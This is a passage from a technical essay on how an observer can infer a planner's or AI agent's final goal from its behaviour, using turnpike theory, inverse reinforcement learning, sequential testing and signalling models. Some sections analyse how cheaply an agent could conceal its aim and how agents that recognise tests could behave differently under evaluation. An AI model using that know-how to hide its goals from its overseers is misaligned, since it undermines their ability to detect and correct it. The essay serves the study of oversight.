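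Cao and colleagues also note that, in their results, recovering a reward means solving a system of linear equations. Even when the solution is unique, small errors in the estimated policy may produce large errors in the reward. A theorem that a goal is identifiable therefore doesn't by itself establish how much measurement noise the inference can tolerate.

### A second environment

Behaviour under different conditions can separate an immediate reward from the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or environments usually determines that reward up to a constant. If Anna and Ben discount the next day by 0.5 instead of 0.9, Anna still books the coast 80% of the time, but Ben books it only 68% of the time. In the random problem with 10 states, Cao and colleagues cut the errors in the recovered reward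 to about a tenth by using the policy for a discount factor of 0.25 as well as the one for 0.95.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a test on the rank of a matrix, which an observer can compute from the environments alone. When only the discount factor differs, the actions' effects must vary enough that only a constant $V$ has the same expected value in the next period under every action.

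They also prove that if some part of the environment, such as the weather, develops on its own, no number of agents or environments is enough to identify the full reward. An agent may like rain, but as long as it can't affect the weather, this preference never affects its choices. We don't need to know the preference to predict the agent's behaviour unless the agent gains some influence over the weather. Similarly, an investor too small to move prices may have preferences about the price level that would affect their behaviour only if they became much larger.

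For someone watching a single long-range planner, the hardest part is getting the second set of observations. An observer can rarely change an agent's patience, but a known chance in each period that everything stops, with no payoff afterwards, has the same effect as heavier discounting. A fixed deadline can also help, because the agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can use this change to identify a running reward that is constant over time, but their theorem requires the observer to know the terminal reward, which is what an observer of final aims is trying to find.

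### Experiments that the observer chooses

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer design the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. The observer can't tell from this maze whether the agent cares only about $x$ or also gets a smaller reward at a square $y$, which it passes through when this doesn't lengthen the trip. After the observer moves the walls, the agent's route shows that it values $y$, and its route in a further maze shows that it prefers $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ at least 11.

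If the observer can create any environment, a short series of experiments is enough to determine the goal. The observer first makes the agent choose between pairs of states in which it could stay forever. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a lottery over the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 1,000 states, this takes about 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to place all the others between them to within 1%. The reward's units and zero point remain arbitrary, but they don't affect behaviour in any environment.

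Real observers have fewer options, so Amin and Singh also study one who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square has a reward of 10 and five have a reward of 1. With a single maze, even the best standard method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They propose choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible in the worst case. This rule eliminates nearly as many as the best possible strategy and needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

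The most direct experiment on a planner near a turnpike is to shorten its horizon. Suppose that at date 10 of the 20-period plan, the observer announces that the plan will end at date 11. The agents in the one-resource example are then within 0.00005 of the turnpike, and an agent with no final aim would stay there. The agents with final aims respond as follows.

| Final aim | First action with 20 periods to go | Action just after the announcement | Final stock |
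|---|---|---|---|
| Must end with one unit | 0.000000004 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earns 2 per unit | 0.000000004 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Wants two units, pays the square of any shortfall | 0.000000004 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The announcement makes the signature about 200 million times as large as it was in the first action. It also distinguishes goals that would have produced the same path throughout the original plan. But the agent loses the rest of that plan, and the method works only if the agent believes the new deadline is real. If the deadline is too short for the agent to reach its goal, the agent may give up, and then its actions won't reveal the goal.

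Offering a trade is less disruptive, but the trade has to concern the end of the plan. Huang and Song's theorem implies that bids for an extra machine today would reveal almost nothing about the agent's goal. Suppose the observer offers one extra unit of stock, to be delivered on the last day and paid for now. An agent that earns 2 per final unit accepts any price below 2, and an agent with no use for final stock refuses any positive price. The most they would pay therefore differs by 2 on the first day, however long the plan is.

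The offer works because it connects today's decision to the final payoff without going through the years in between. The agent must trust the observer to deliver, and it must be unable to resell the goods. If it could resell them, it would buy them at any price below the resale price, whatever its final goal.

### Behaviour outside the observed conditions

So far we have assumed that the observer and the agent agree about how the world works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) drops this assumption. Its observer sees an AI system's decisions and how well they turn out, but not the system's model of the world. All the observer knows about that model is that it correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the conditions already seen.

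In the main example, the system chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure a second drug will hold at a certain level. Among earlier patients at that level, one treatment always worked and the other worked half the time. But only 40% of patients were at that level, and the system could have many different beliefs about how the rest would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The advantage the system expects from the first treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

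That calculation assumes the system's goal is what the records measure. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system with a hidden goal. If at least 90% of the outcomes that count as successes in the records are also successes by the hidden goal, the range they can guarantee is −0.64 to 0.82. Without an assumed link between the records and the hidden goal, the range is −1 to 1, and past behaviour gives no information. Past behaviour also cannot rule out any decision if the system learns that part of its environment has changed but not how, even if the observer knows the goal.

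These theorems are about single decisions, but they suggest a problem for long plans too. The closing phase is a new situation, since the observer hasn't yet seen the agent leave the turnpike. Two planners who want the same fleet may disagree about how fast a shipyard can work at full capacity. They could build the same steelworks for years and then switch to ships at different dates, and an observer might mistake this for a difference in goals.

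An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents that respond to signs of being evaluated, such as the style of a prompt. The paper's theorem is that no test result can separate two agents that behave identically in everything the test can cover and differently elsewhere. The theorem assumes that such a pair exists, and its conclusion follows almost immediately, so it can't show how common such pairs are among real systems. Agents with different final aims that share a turnpike can form such a pair without recognising a test or intending to deceive.

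Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit that is more useful for designing experiments. The less an agent's surroundings reveal about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. If the surroundings carry 0.005 nats of information about whether it is being tested, and tests and ordinary use are equally common, the probability of any given response can differ between the two by at most 10 percentage points. An observer who shortens a deadline to learn about an agent's final aim should therefore make the change look as if it had an ordinary cause.

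## How much warning a noisy observer gets, and what concealment costs

Real measurements contain errors, and an agent that knows someone is watching may prefer to conceal its aim. The one-resource example lets us quantify both problems. Two agents whose destinations differ by $D$ units have stocks that differ by about $De^{-\nu h}$ when $h$ units of time remain. Unless a source is named, the numbers below are original calculations, most of them from this example with $\nu=1$.

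### From signature to evidence

Suppose each reading of the stock equals the true stock plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. The agent is A, the rival goal is B, the signature at that date is $d$, and the error in the reading is $\varepsilon$. The reading then lies $\varepsilon$ from A's predicted stock and $d+\varepsilon$ from B's, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

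$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\frac{(d+\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{2s^2}=\frac{d^2+2d\varepsilon}{2s^2}.$$

The error averages zero, so each reading adds an average of $d^2/(2s^2)$ nats of evidence. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) uses to measure how far apart two hypotheses are. A signature as large as the noise gives 0.5 nats per reading, and one a tenth as large gives 0.005.

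An observer with 3 nats of evidence has odds of about 20 to 1, but only on average. The total varies between cases, with a variance twice its mean, and at 3 nats the readings still favour the wrong goal in 11% of cases. Cutting that error rate to 1% takes 10.8 nats.

### Warning of a terminal goal

Suppose the observer takes one reading per unit of time and the latest comes with $h$ units to go. On a long plan, the evidence from all readings so far is a geometric sum:

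$$E(h)=\frac{D^2e^{-2\nu h}}{2s^2\,(1-e^{-2\nu})}.$$

With destinations one unit apart and noise of 0.01, the evidence reaches 3 nats about 3.8 units before the end. The last column below gives the chance that the observer has detected A's goal by then, using a test that mistakes B for A 5% of the time.

| Time to go | Difference in stock | Evidence so far (nats) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
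| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000012 | 5% |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.00065 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.036 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.26 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.9 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 14 | over 99.9% |

Ten units before the end, the observer does no better than someone who accuses 5% of agents at random. Three units before the end, the answer is practically certain. If the observer needs five units to respond, only the 18% detection rate at five units before the end matters, however reliable the later readings are. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) makes the same point about safety-critical systems, where a late alarm is useless. It recommends judging a detector by its probability of success within a fixed time rather than by its average delay.

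Better instruments help surprisingly little. Solving the formula for $h$ gives

$$h=\frac1\nu\ln\frac Ds-\frac1{2\nu}\ln\bigl(2E\,(1-e^{-2\nu})\bigr).$$

Warning time depends only logarithmically on the noise, because the signature shrinks by a constant factor with each unit of time before the end. Reducing the noise tenfold lets the observer detect a signature one tenth as large, which adds only $\ln 10=2.3$ units of warning. Averaging observations of 100 independent copies of the agent also cuts the noise tenfold. Taking 100 readings per unit of time instead of one adds 1.9 units. To have 3 nats of evidence halfway through a 20-unit plan, the observer would need noise of 0.00002, or about 250,000 copies.

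The same improvement in measurement adds more warning when the signature decays more slowly. At the decay rate of 0.587 per period in Huang and Song's test problem, measuring ten times more precisely adds 3.9 periods. For the investor who owes a fixed sum, the signature fades at the interest rate, so at 3% a tenfold improvement makes a payment just as visible 77 years further off, given the same present wealth.

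The result is very different for the gold buyers, who pay nothing for storage. One must deliver 1,000 bars in twenty years and the other 1,100, so the gap between their stocks grows by 5 bars a year. An observer whose yearly count has an error of 10 bars has more than 3 nats of evidence by the fourth count, 16 years before delivery. With the same noise relative to the difference in goals, the observer in the one-resource example gets 1.5 units of warning.

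### A small running payoff

A goal that earns reward along the way leaves a lasting signature. Suppose both agents incur a penalty of $x^2$ for being away from a shared target at 0, and each also has a private target with a weight of only 0.01, at $+1$ for agent A and $-1$ for agent B. A settles where $x^2+0.01(x-1)^2$ is smallest, at $0.01/1.01=0.0099$, and B settles at $-0.0099$. The signature is the gap between them, a constant 0.0198.

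Even with noise of 0.1, five times the signature, each reading adds 0.0196 nats, so about 153 readings give 3 nats. Both agents start with the same stock, so the signature takes a few units to build up, and the observer needs about one more reading. In a plan of 1,000 units, the observer knows the private target with almost 850 units to go. At the same noise, a terminal difference of one unit, fifty times the signature, would show only 1.5 units before the end.

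Cutting the noise tenfold reduces the number of readings needed to detect a running payoff by a factor of a hundred, but it gives only 2.3 units more warning of a terminal goal. A running payoff still takes time to detect. Over a plan of only 20 units with noise of 0.1, the observer gathers less than 0.4 nats of evidence.

An observer who doesn't know in advance how many readings to take can stop as soon as the likelihood ratio reaches 20 to 1. If the agent is really B, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in favour of A is at most 5%, however long the observer watches. An observer who knows the exact shape of the noise needs far fewer readings. *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* (2026) describes a test that assumes only that the readings lie in a known range. For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the test stops when the evidence after $n$ readings reaches $1+\log(2(1+n)/\alpha)$.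 With that threshold and the same 0.0196 nats per reading, 153 readings would become about 560. As the false-alarm rate gets smaller, the extra terms matter less, and the expected number of readings approaches $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the evidence per reading.

### What the observer doesn't know

These calculations compare two known goals and assume everything else is known. In practice, the observer has to rule out every combination of goal and circumstances that could produce the same readings. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* gives lower bounds on the number of readings needed by any test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. These bounds grow at least in proportion to the inverse of the evidence per reading against the nearest rival explanation. If a rival explanation fits equally well, that evidence is zero and no number of readings is enough.

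An observer who doesn't know where the turnpike is cannot identify a private target in the running payoff from the agent's resting point alone. An agent with a shared target at 0 and a private target at $+1$ rests at 0.0099, and so does one with a shared target at 0.02 and a private target at $-1$. If the observer estimates the turnpike from the technology with a standard error of 0.01, the evidence about the private target never exceeds 2 nats, even after a million readings. This uncertainty matters much less for a terminal goal, because the goal's signature grows while the turnpike stays fixed. If the agent starts on the turnpike, an observer who has to learn the turnpike's position from 16 earlier readings loses less than 0.1 units of warning.

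A mistake about the starting stock has almost no effect by the time a terminal goal shows. It matters more when later stocks still depend on the starting level. For example, an observer who doesn't know how many bars the gold buyers started with needs six yearly counts instead of four.

An observer who doesn't know the agent's deadline can tell before it arrives whether the agent wants more or less than the turnpike level, but not how much it wants or when. For example, an agent that wants one unit at date $T$ and one that wants 2.7 units at $T+1$ follow exactly the same path until $T$, if both start on the turnpike.

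A longer list of candidate goals shortens the warning only modestly, unless some of the goals lie close together. Picking one goal out of a thousand equally likely ones takes about 10 nats of evidence against each rival instead of 3, which shortens the warning from 3.8 units to 3.2. But if the observer has to distinguish a destination of 1 from one of 1.1, the warning falls to 1.5 units.

A low prior probability has about the same effect as a thousand candidates. Suppose one agent in a thousand has the aim that worries the observer. After evidence that favors this aim by 20 to 1, the probability that a given agent has it is still only 2%. Reaching posterior odds of 20 to 1 again requires about 10 nats of evidence, or about 505 readings for the small running payoff.

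### Agents that are only nearly optimal

So far the agent has followed its best path exactly, and all the errors have been the observer's. Suppose instead that the agent's path differs from the best one by $y(t)$, with the same start and end. Costs in the one-resource example are quadratic, and small changes to an optimal path have no first-order effect, so the extra cost is exactly

$$\int_0^T\left(\nu^2y^2+\dot y^2\right)dt.$$

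Being off by $Y$ at one date in the middle of the plan adds at least $2\nu Y^2$ to the cost, so an agent that accepts an extra cost of $e$ can stray by up to $\sqrt{e/(2\nu)}$. If $\nu=1$ and the agent starts on the turnpike, reaching a destination one unit away has a cost of 1.0. An agent that tolerates 1% more can stray by 0.07, which is more than the signature until 2.6 time units before the end. Halfway through a 20-unit plan, a deviation as large as the signature adds only four billionths to the cost, so a real planner probably wouldn't correct it.

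Such an agent would still stay near the turnpike. Grüne shows that the usual proof also covers plans whose total loss is within some $\delta$ of the minimum, because the total penalty for distance from the turnpike can rise by at most $\delta$. So small errors can easily hide the signature without moving the agent far from the turnpike. Discounting weakens this result. *Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* guarantees that a nearly optimal path stays near the turnpike only up to a certain date, which comes earlier the more the agent deviates from the optimum. Discounting gives mistakes in the distant future little weight today, so an agent with a 5% discount rate and a fixed tolerance for losses can stray about twice as far with every additional 28 years.

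Economists had the same difficulty with household data. In *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, Cochrane (1989) calculated how much a consumer loses by spending each period's whole income instead of following the best plan for saving. In the settings that popular tests assumed, the loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 per quarter. A household would hardly notice this, so its behaviour is weak evidence about its preferences. Cochrane proposed treating the range of choices that lose only a trivial amount as "economic standard errors" around a model's predictions. An observer trying to infer final aims can't rely on a signature inside that range, even with perfect instruments.

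*Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (Chetty 2009) turned this idea into a formula for how demand responds to prices. If people accept losses worth 1% of their spending on a good and the price elasticity is 1, the amount they buy can be about 14% above or below the optimum. When the choice is whether to buy at all, the share of people buying can be off by only about 1%. A small error in quantity causes almost no loss because the benefit changes very little near the best quantity, but most people who make the wrong yes-or-no choice suffer a loss in proportion to how strongly they preferred the other option. An observer should therefore trust an agent's decision to build a dock more than the dock's exact size.

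Collecting more data may not solve the problem, because Chetty's bounds hold even with an infinite sample. The errors are systematic. For example, people who find it hard to change their habits respond too little to a new tax, and averaging over more of them doesn't remove the bias. Larger changes in incentives help. If demand responds to a 20% price change with an observed elasticity of 0.2, the true elasticity could be as high as 2.3 when people tolerate losses of 1%. With a 40% change and the same observed elasticity, the upper limit is 0.85. Chetty concludes that a few large changes are more informative than many small ones. Someone watching a long-range planner may likewise learn more from one crisis in which mistakes have serious consequences than from years of routine readings.

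The 2.3 units of extra warning from watching 100 copies likewise depend on the copies making independent errors. If all of them share a flaw that keeps their stock 0.02 too high, the observer will find a stable average deviation of 0.02 and may mistake it for the effect of a goal.

Errors that last for a while but eventually fade fall in between. Suppose the noise of 0.1 comes from the agent's own mistakes, and nine tenths of each mistake carries over to the next reading. The small running payoff then takes about 2,900 readings to detect instead of 153. A terminal goal becomes slightly easier to detect, because slow errors mostly cancel when the observer subtracts each reading from the next, while a fast-growing signature doesn't. An observer who knows how persistent the errors are gains about 0.4 units of warning.

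### What it costs to show nothing

An agent that wants to hide its aim could stay on the turnpike longer than its best plan requires. In the one-resource example, the minimum cost of moving from the turnpike to a destination one unit away in time $h$ is $\nu\coth\nu h$, where $\coth z=\cosh z/\sinh z$, compared with $\nu$ when time is unlimited. When $\nu=1$, showing nothing until $h$ units before the end therefore raises the minimum cost of the closing phase by a fraction $\coth h-1$.

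| Time to go when the agent leaves | Extra cost of the closing phase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.009% |

The 31% case is the simple plan that Trélat and Zuazua describe, which leaves the turnpike one unit before the end. An agent that leaves five units before the end loses almost nothing. An agent with no reason to hide would follow the same path if it were slightly lazy about small corrections.

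The observer with noise of 0.01 had 3 nats of information about the agent's goal by 3.8 time units before the end. Staying on the turnpike until then would leave the agent only 0.1% worse off. Better instruments make this trade-off worse for the observer, as the next table shows.

| Noise | Time to go when evidence reaches 3 nats | Agent's extra cost of showing nothing until then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 11% |
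| 0.01 | 3.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 6.1 | 0.001% |

The evidence and the agent's loss from removing it both grow with the square of the signature. A signature $d$ gives $d^2/(2s^2)$ nats, and an agent that gives up the corresponding adjustment loses about $Kd^2$, where $K$ measures how steeply its loss rises away from the optimum. The agent therefore loses $2Ks^2$ for each nat it removes, whatever the size of the signature. A more precise instrument (smaller $s$) can detect fainter signatures, but the agent loses less by removing them. Early warning from a very sensitive instrument is therefore dependable only if the agent doesn't know about the instrument or doesn't care what the observer learns.

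Concealment delays the evidence but can't prevent it. An agent that stays on the turnpike until two time units before the end must then move fast, and one time unit later it has 0.32 of the unit it wants. With noise of 0.01, a single reading at that point gives more than 500 nats of evidence about its aim. The observer therefore gets between one and two time units of warning instead of 3.8.

A running payoff is different, because an agent can't hide it for the whole plan and still enjoy it. Agent A's small private target brings it to 0.0099. If A stays at 0 instead, it saves nothing on its private penalty and acts exactly like an agent that has no private target. An observer who sees no trace of a running payoff over a long plan can conclude that the agent isn't pursuing one to any important extent, even if it would like to. (If the agent is only waiting for a later date to start, its goal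 belongs with the terminal ones.)

Limits on how fast an agent can accumulate resources also help the observer. If an agent has no units with 29 periods to go and can add at most 2 per period, it can reach only 58. The observer can therefore rule out an aim that needs 60, however much the agent was willing to sacrifice for secrecy. The reliability of this inference depends on how accurately the observer knows the limit and what the agent owns.

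All-or-nothing choices fall between these cases. With two equally profitable ports, the trader who wants to finish in the north could hide this only by going south first and paying 3 to move later. The early choice is therefore good evidence of the trader's aim if hiding it is worth less than 3 to the trader.

### Pooling and separating

Economists study this kind of problem as signalling. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers employers who can't observe how productive applicants are but can see their education. He argues that employers can use education to tell productive applicants from unproductive ones only if it costs the productive ones less. Otherwise everyone facing the same wages would choose the same education.

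In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. A level $y$ of education costs the first kind $y$ and the second kind $y/2$, and it doesn't make anyone more productive. Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone with at least $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant gets no education if $2-y^*<1$, and a more productive one gets $y^*$ if $2-y^*/2>1$. For any $y^*$ between 1 and 2, the two kinds choose differently and the employer's beliefs are correct, so this is a separating equilibrium. There are also pooling equilibria, in which everyone chooses the same level and, as Spence puts it, education "conveys no information". *Information Revelation Through Signalling* (2022) calls everything in between semi-separating, as when some types share a signal and others don't.

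Staying on the turnpike can play the part of education. For an agent with no final aim it costs nothing. For an agent with a destination one unit away, it costs $\coth h-1$ as a share of the closing phase. Suppose the observer inspects the stock once, with $h$ units to go, and that being identified would cost the agent $G$, measured in the same way. The agent follows its best path and reveals itself only if $G$ is less than the cost of staying. At an inspection five units before the end, the costs for the two kinds of agent are 0 and 0.009%, so even a slight wish for privacy leads to pooling. One unit before the end, they are 0 and 31%, and an agent has to care a lot about being identified before it would stay. (An agent might also hide part of its signature for less, so these are upper limits.)

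A later inspection is therefore more reliable but leaves less time to act on the result. If the observer thinks $G$ is at most 1%, an agent still on the turnpike 2.6 units before the end probably doesn't have this aim. If $G$ could be 100%, the observer has to wait until 0.55 units before the end to conclude the same. Before those times, finding the agent on the turnpike should hardly change the observer's opinion.

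Spence also distinguishes signals, which people can change, from indices, such as age, which they can't. He adds that a characteristic people could change in principle works as an index when they would lose more by changing it than they could gain. The shipyard's speed limit and an agent's position very near the end both work like indices. But the agent can change its exact holdings in the middle of the plan and lose almost nothing.

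*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) applies the same ideas to AI advisers. A friendly adviser can separate itself from an unfriendly one if earning trust requires giving help that the unfriendly adviser would never want to give, even to be trusted later. Otherwise the unfriendly adviser copies whatever the friendly one does. Whether current AI models can tell when someone is testing them is a separate, experimental question.

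*Only Time Will Tell* (2020) shows that repeated observation may reveal an agent's type only gradually, even when observers see its actions perfectly, because the agent may randomize its actions. Better measurement won't reduce the observers' uncertainty in that case. Heinsalu (2017), in *Good signals gone bad*, studies a sender whose effort observers see only through noise. In some equilibria, the type that finds effort harder puts in more of it at first, because the other type can make up for a poor start later. The same signal therefore indicates different types at different times, depending on which type the observers expect to send it.

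The formula $d^2/(2s^2)$ takes the two paths as given, so it doesn't allow for such switches. If agents adapt to being watched, slightly more dock capacity than usual may in one decade indicate that an agent aims to have ships, and in the next indicate nothing. An observer who learned this sign from agents that didn't know they were being watched would have to check it again on agents that do.

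## Experiments with planners, trained policies and language-model agents

The results so far concern agents that solve their planning problem exactly or almost exactly. Trained systems pick up habits, misjudge their surroundings and may react to being watched. Experiments can measure how much such systems' behaviour reveals about their goals, but most experiments use tasks of a few dozen steps, and the agents usually head straight for their goals without first going through a long accumulation phase that every goal requires.

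### Comparing the costs of paths

Goal recognition is the branch of AI research that tries to infer an agent's goal from its actions. One of its standard methods comes from Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 and 2010 papers. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) formalises the method as a comparison of two plans for each candidate goal. The first is the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal, and the second is the lowest-cost plan that reaches it and also contains the observed actions in the right order. The difference in cost is the detour the agent would have made if that were its goal, and the observer picks the goal with the smallest detour. The observer can miss some of the actions, because the second plan only has to contain the observed ones.

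Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, give the example of a robot in the middle of the bottom row of a grid. Its goal is either the top left or the top right corner, each six moves away. If it starts by moving left, the detour is zero for the left corner and two moves for the right one, so the goal is clear at once. If it goes straight up, the detour stays zero for both corners for four moves.

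Those four moves give the grid a worst-case distinctiveness of four, the length of the longest opening sequence that best plans for two goals can share. (With more than two goals, it is the largest value for any pair.) The robot can therefore hide its goal for two thirds of the trip while still following a best plan. Pozanco and colleagues also define a counterpart, which measures how early a goal could show. It is zero here, because a best plan can also start with a move left, which reveals the goal at once. An observer can make the robot reveal its goal immediately by blocking only one move, the first step up. Protecting the robot's privacy requires blocking four moves, so that it must go straight up.

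Cost comparison works less well near a turnpike. In the one-resource example with a decay rate of 1 and a plan lasting 20 time units, agent A aims to finish one unit above the turnpike, at a cost of 1.0, and agent B aims to stay on it. If B followed A's path until five time units before the end, its cost would rise by only 0.00009. A's cost would rise by the same amount if it stayed on the turnpike until then. The method can therefore separate the two goals only when hiding them would add substantially to an agent's cost.

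Worst-case distinctiveness is hard to apply to smooth problems. Suppose one agent must end one unit above the turnpike and another one unit below. Their best paths differ from the start, so the measure is zero. But Pozanco and colleagues also allow for agents that accept somewhat worse plans. If both agents accept paths 1% worse than their best, they can stay together on the turnpike for 17.3 of the 20 units. A tolerance of 0.1% gives 16.2 units and a tolerance of 10% gives 18.5, so the result depends little on the exact tolerance.

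Real agents can also depart from the best plan in systematic ways. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) therefore use a model of the agent's behavior to calculate how many opening actions are the same across goals. The model can be a formula for impatience or a neural network trained on human choices. They trained a second network to predict this number for any layout, and used it to search for changes that would reveal goals sooner. In experiments with human participants, the redesigned environments made people's goals easier to infer.

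In one of their test environments, based on the video game *Overcooked*, the agent's goal is to make one of two recipes by collecting onions and tomatoes and putting them in a pot. If both recipes need an onion, fetching one first doesn't show which recipe the agent is making. This is a small version of building steelworks for either ships or houses, with only two possible goals and a shared phase that lasts only as long as it takes to fetch a few ingredients.

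### Simulated walkers with 24 destinations

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a simulated walker's destination becomes clear. The walkers have 24 possible destinations in six categories, such as places to eat or attend class. Each walker has stable preferences and takes a nearly shortest path with some random variation. Some wrongly believe that certain places are closed and choose others instead.

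The main model takes as input part of the current walk, ten earlier walks by the same walker and five recent ones. Doering and colleagues trained it on 2,040 walks for which the simulator supplied the true destinations, preferences and beliefs, and tested it on 480 others. The table shows how often its first guess was right, alongside the results of a simpler model given only the current path. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

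| Share of the walk seen | Current path only | Path and earlier walks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 30% | 16.5% | 24.1% |
| 50% | 28.0% | 36.3% |
| 70% | 36.4% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 51.5% | 58.5% |

The early success comes mostly from data on the walker's habits. A rule that ignores the current walk and ranks destinations by how often the walker had gone there before scores 12.3%. With 480 test walks, the main model's 1.6-point lead over this rule could easily be chance. For walkers not in its training data, the model did worse than the rule after a tenth of the walk, at 11.7% against 15.4%. The path becomes useful later, and throughout the walk the main model stays 7 to 11 points ahead of the model given only the path.

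Doering and colleagues also built a near-optimal Bayesian observer. It starts from the walker's past visits and assumes that a step is more likely the closer it brings the walker to the destination. It was right 34.8% of the time at the halfway point, slightly less often than the main model. Its accuracy rose to 67.7% after nine tenths of the walk and 93.1% at the end, so more than a quarter of its final accuracy came from the last tenth of the path.

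A walk differs from a plan near a turnpike because walkers aren't penalized for being away from a common route, so their paths can separate as soon as the streets allow. Walkers are more like the gold buyers, whose purchases differ from the first year, than the agents that wait on the turnpike. The low early accuracy comes from random steps, shared streets and the number of destinations. The walking results show how an observer can use records of an agent's past goals to make good early predictions, but someone watching a planner's first long project has no such records. The results also don't provide an estimate of how visible a final aim would be during accumulation.

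### What an action reveals about the distant future

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies policies that receive a goal as an input, such as a final arrangement of cubes for a robot arm. With such a policy, researchers can change the goal while holding everything else fixed and measure how much the next action changes. For a small change of goal, this measures the goal signature in the action, so it is close to what the turnpike theorems bound.

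Such policies often learn from recordings that don't state a goal. The trainer picks a moment in a recording, picks a later state from the same recording, and treats that state as if it had been the goal all along. Zhou and colleagues ask how much the action $A$ at the chosen moment reveals about the state $S_k$ that follows $k$ steps later, if the current state is already known. They measure this by the mutual information $I(A;S_k)$, the average evidence that one gives about the other. For a still later state $S_m$, the information that $A$ gives about both states together can be split in two ways:

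$$I(A;S_k)+I(A;S_m\mid S_k)=I(A;S_m)+I(A;S_k\mid S_m).$$

They assume that what happens after step $k$ depends only on the state at step $k$. Once $S_k$ is known, $S_m$ then gives no further information about the earlier action, so the second term on the left is zero and

$$I(A;S_k)-I(A;S_m)=I(A;S_k\mid S_m)\ge 0.$$

An action therefore never carries more information about a distant state than about a nearer one. It carries less when paths merge, that is, when two intermediate states that suggest different earlier actions can lead to the same later state.

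Suppose a robot arm puts three cubes in their places in random order. Its first choice of cube has three equally likely outcomes, or 1.10 nats of uncertainty. After one placement, the state shows which cube it chose. After two, the first choice could be either of the placed cubes, so the state's information about that choice falls to 0.41 nats. After all three, the information is zero because all six orders end in the same arrangement.

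This differs from a theorem about optimal agents. The recorded behaviour can be aimless, and the "goals" are just states that it happened to reach. The result gives no decay rate, and the information can stay constant for any number of steps if paths don't merge. More importantly for an observer, the assumption excludes agents with a lasting hidden aim. For example, suppose commuters who live in the north leave an office by the north door and those who live in the south leave by the south door, but they all walk to the same station before taking the train home. Seeing which door a commuter uses tells an observer nothing about where they will be in ten minutes, when everyone will be at the station, but it does show whether they will be in the north or the south in an hour. The inequality fails because what commuters do at the station depends on where they live, and the state "at the station"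 doesn't include that.

Planners with different final aims are like these commuters, and the turnpike is like the station. The proposition therefore can't rule out that a planner's early action reveals more about its final state than about the years in between.

Another result by Zhou and colleagues is closer to the turnpike theorems because it involves the value of actions. If an agent discounts a reward at the goal by a factor of 0.99 per step, it loses 0.4% of the reward by wasting one step when the goal is 100 steps away, and 0.00004% when the goal is 1,000 steps away. For one common training rule, Zhou and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the policy can depart from the average behaviour in the recordings. The limit depends on these differences in value and on how much actions reveal about goals. When both are small, the policy must act almost the same whatever goal it receives.

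In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on distant goals also became worse at reaching nearby ones. To separate this from the difficulty of long tasks, they used a perfect planner that broke each test into short stages. Policies that only copied recorded actions deteriorated badly as their training goals became more distant, while those that used reinforcement learning, which also takes the value of actions into account, deteriorated less. In both groups, actions came to depend less on the goal and more on the current state, even when the goal was close.

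Some of this insensitivity makes sense. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the target position for a cube shouldn't affect how the arm moves before it has grasped the cube. But insensitivity to nearby goals is a defect, which they partly repaired by training a policy to react to changes in the current state in the same way as a policy that had only seen short-range goals. With this training, the policy's actions depended more on the goal, and its success rate in tasks with three cubes rose from 4% to 30%.

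A trained system may show no signature of its goal at a given stage for at least two reasons. The best plans for different goals may coincide at that stage, or the training method may have taught the system to ignore its goal. In the second case, the system may also pursue the goal badly later.

### Keys that open nothing

Language models can show the opposite problem, where deviations appear to serve a goal but don't come from one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids one step at a time towards a marked square, with the whole map visible to it. Rotating or reflecting the map did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

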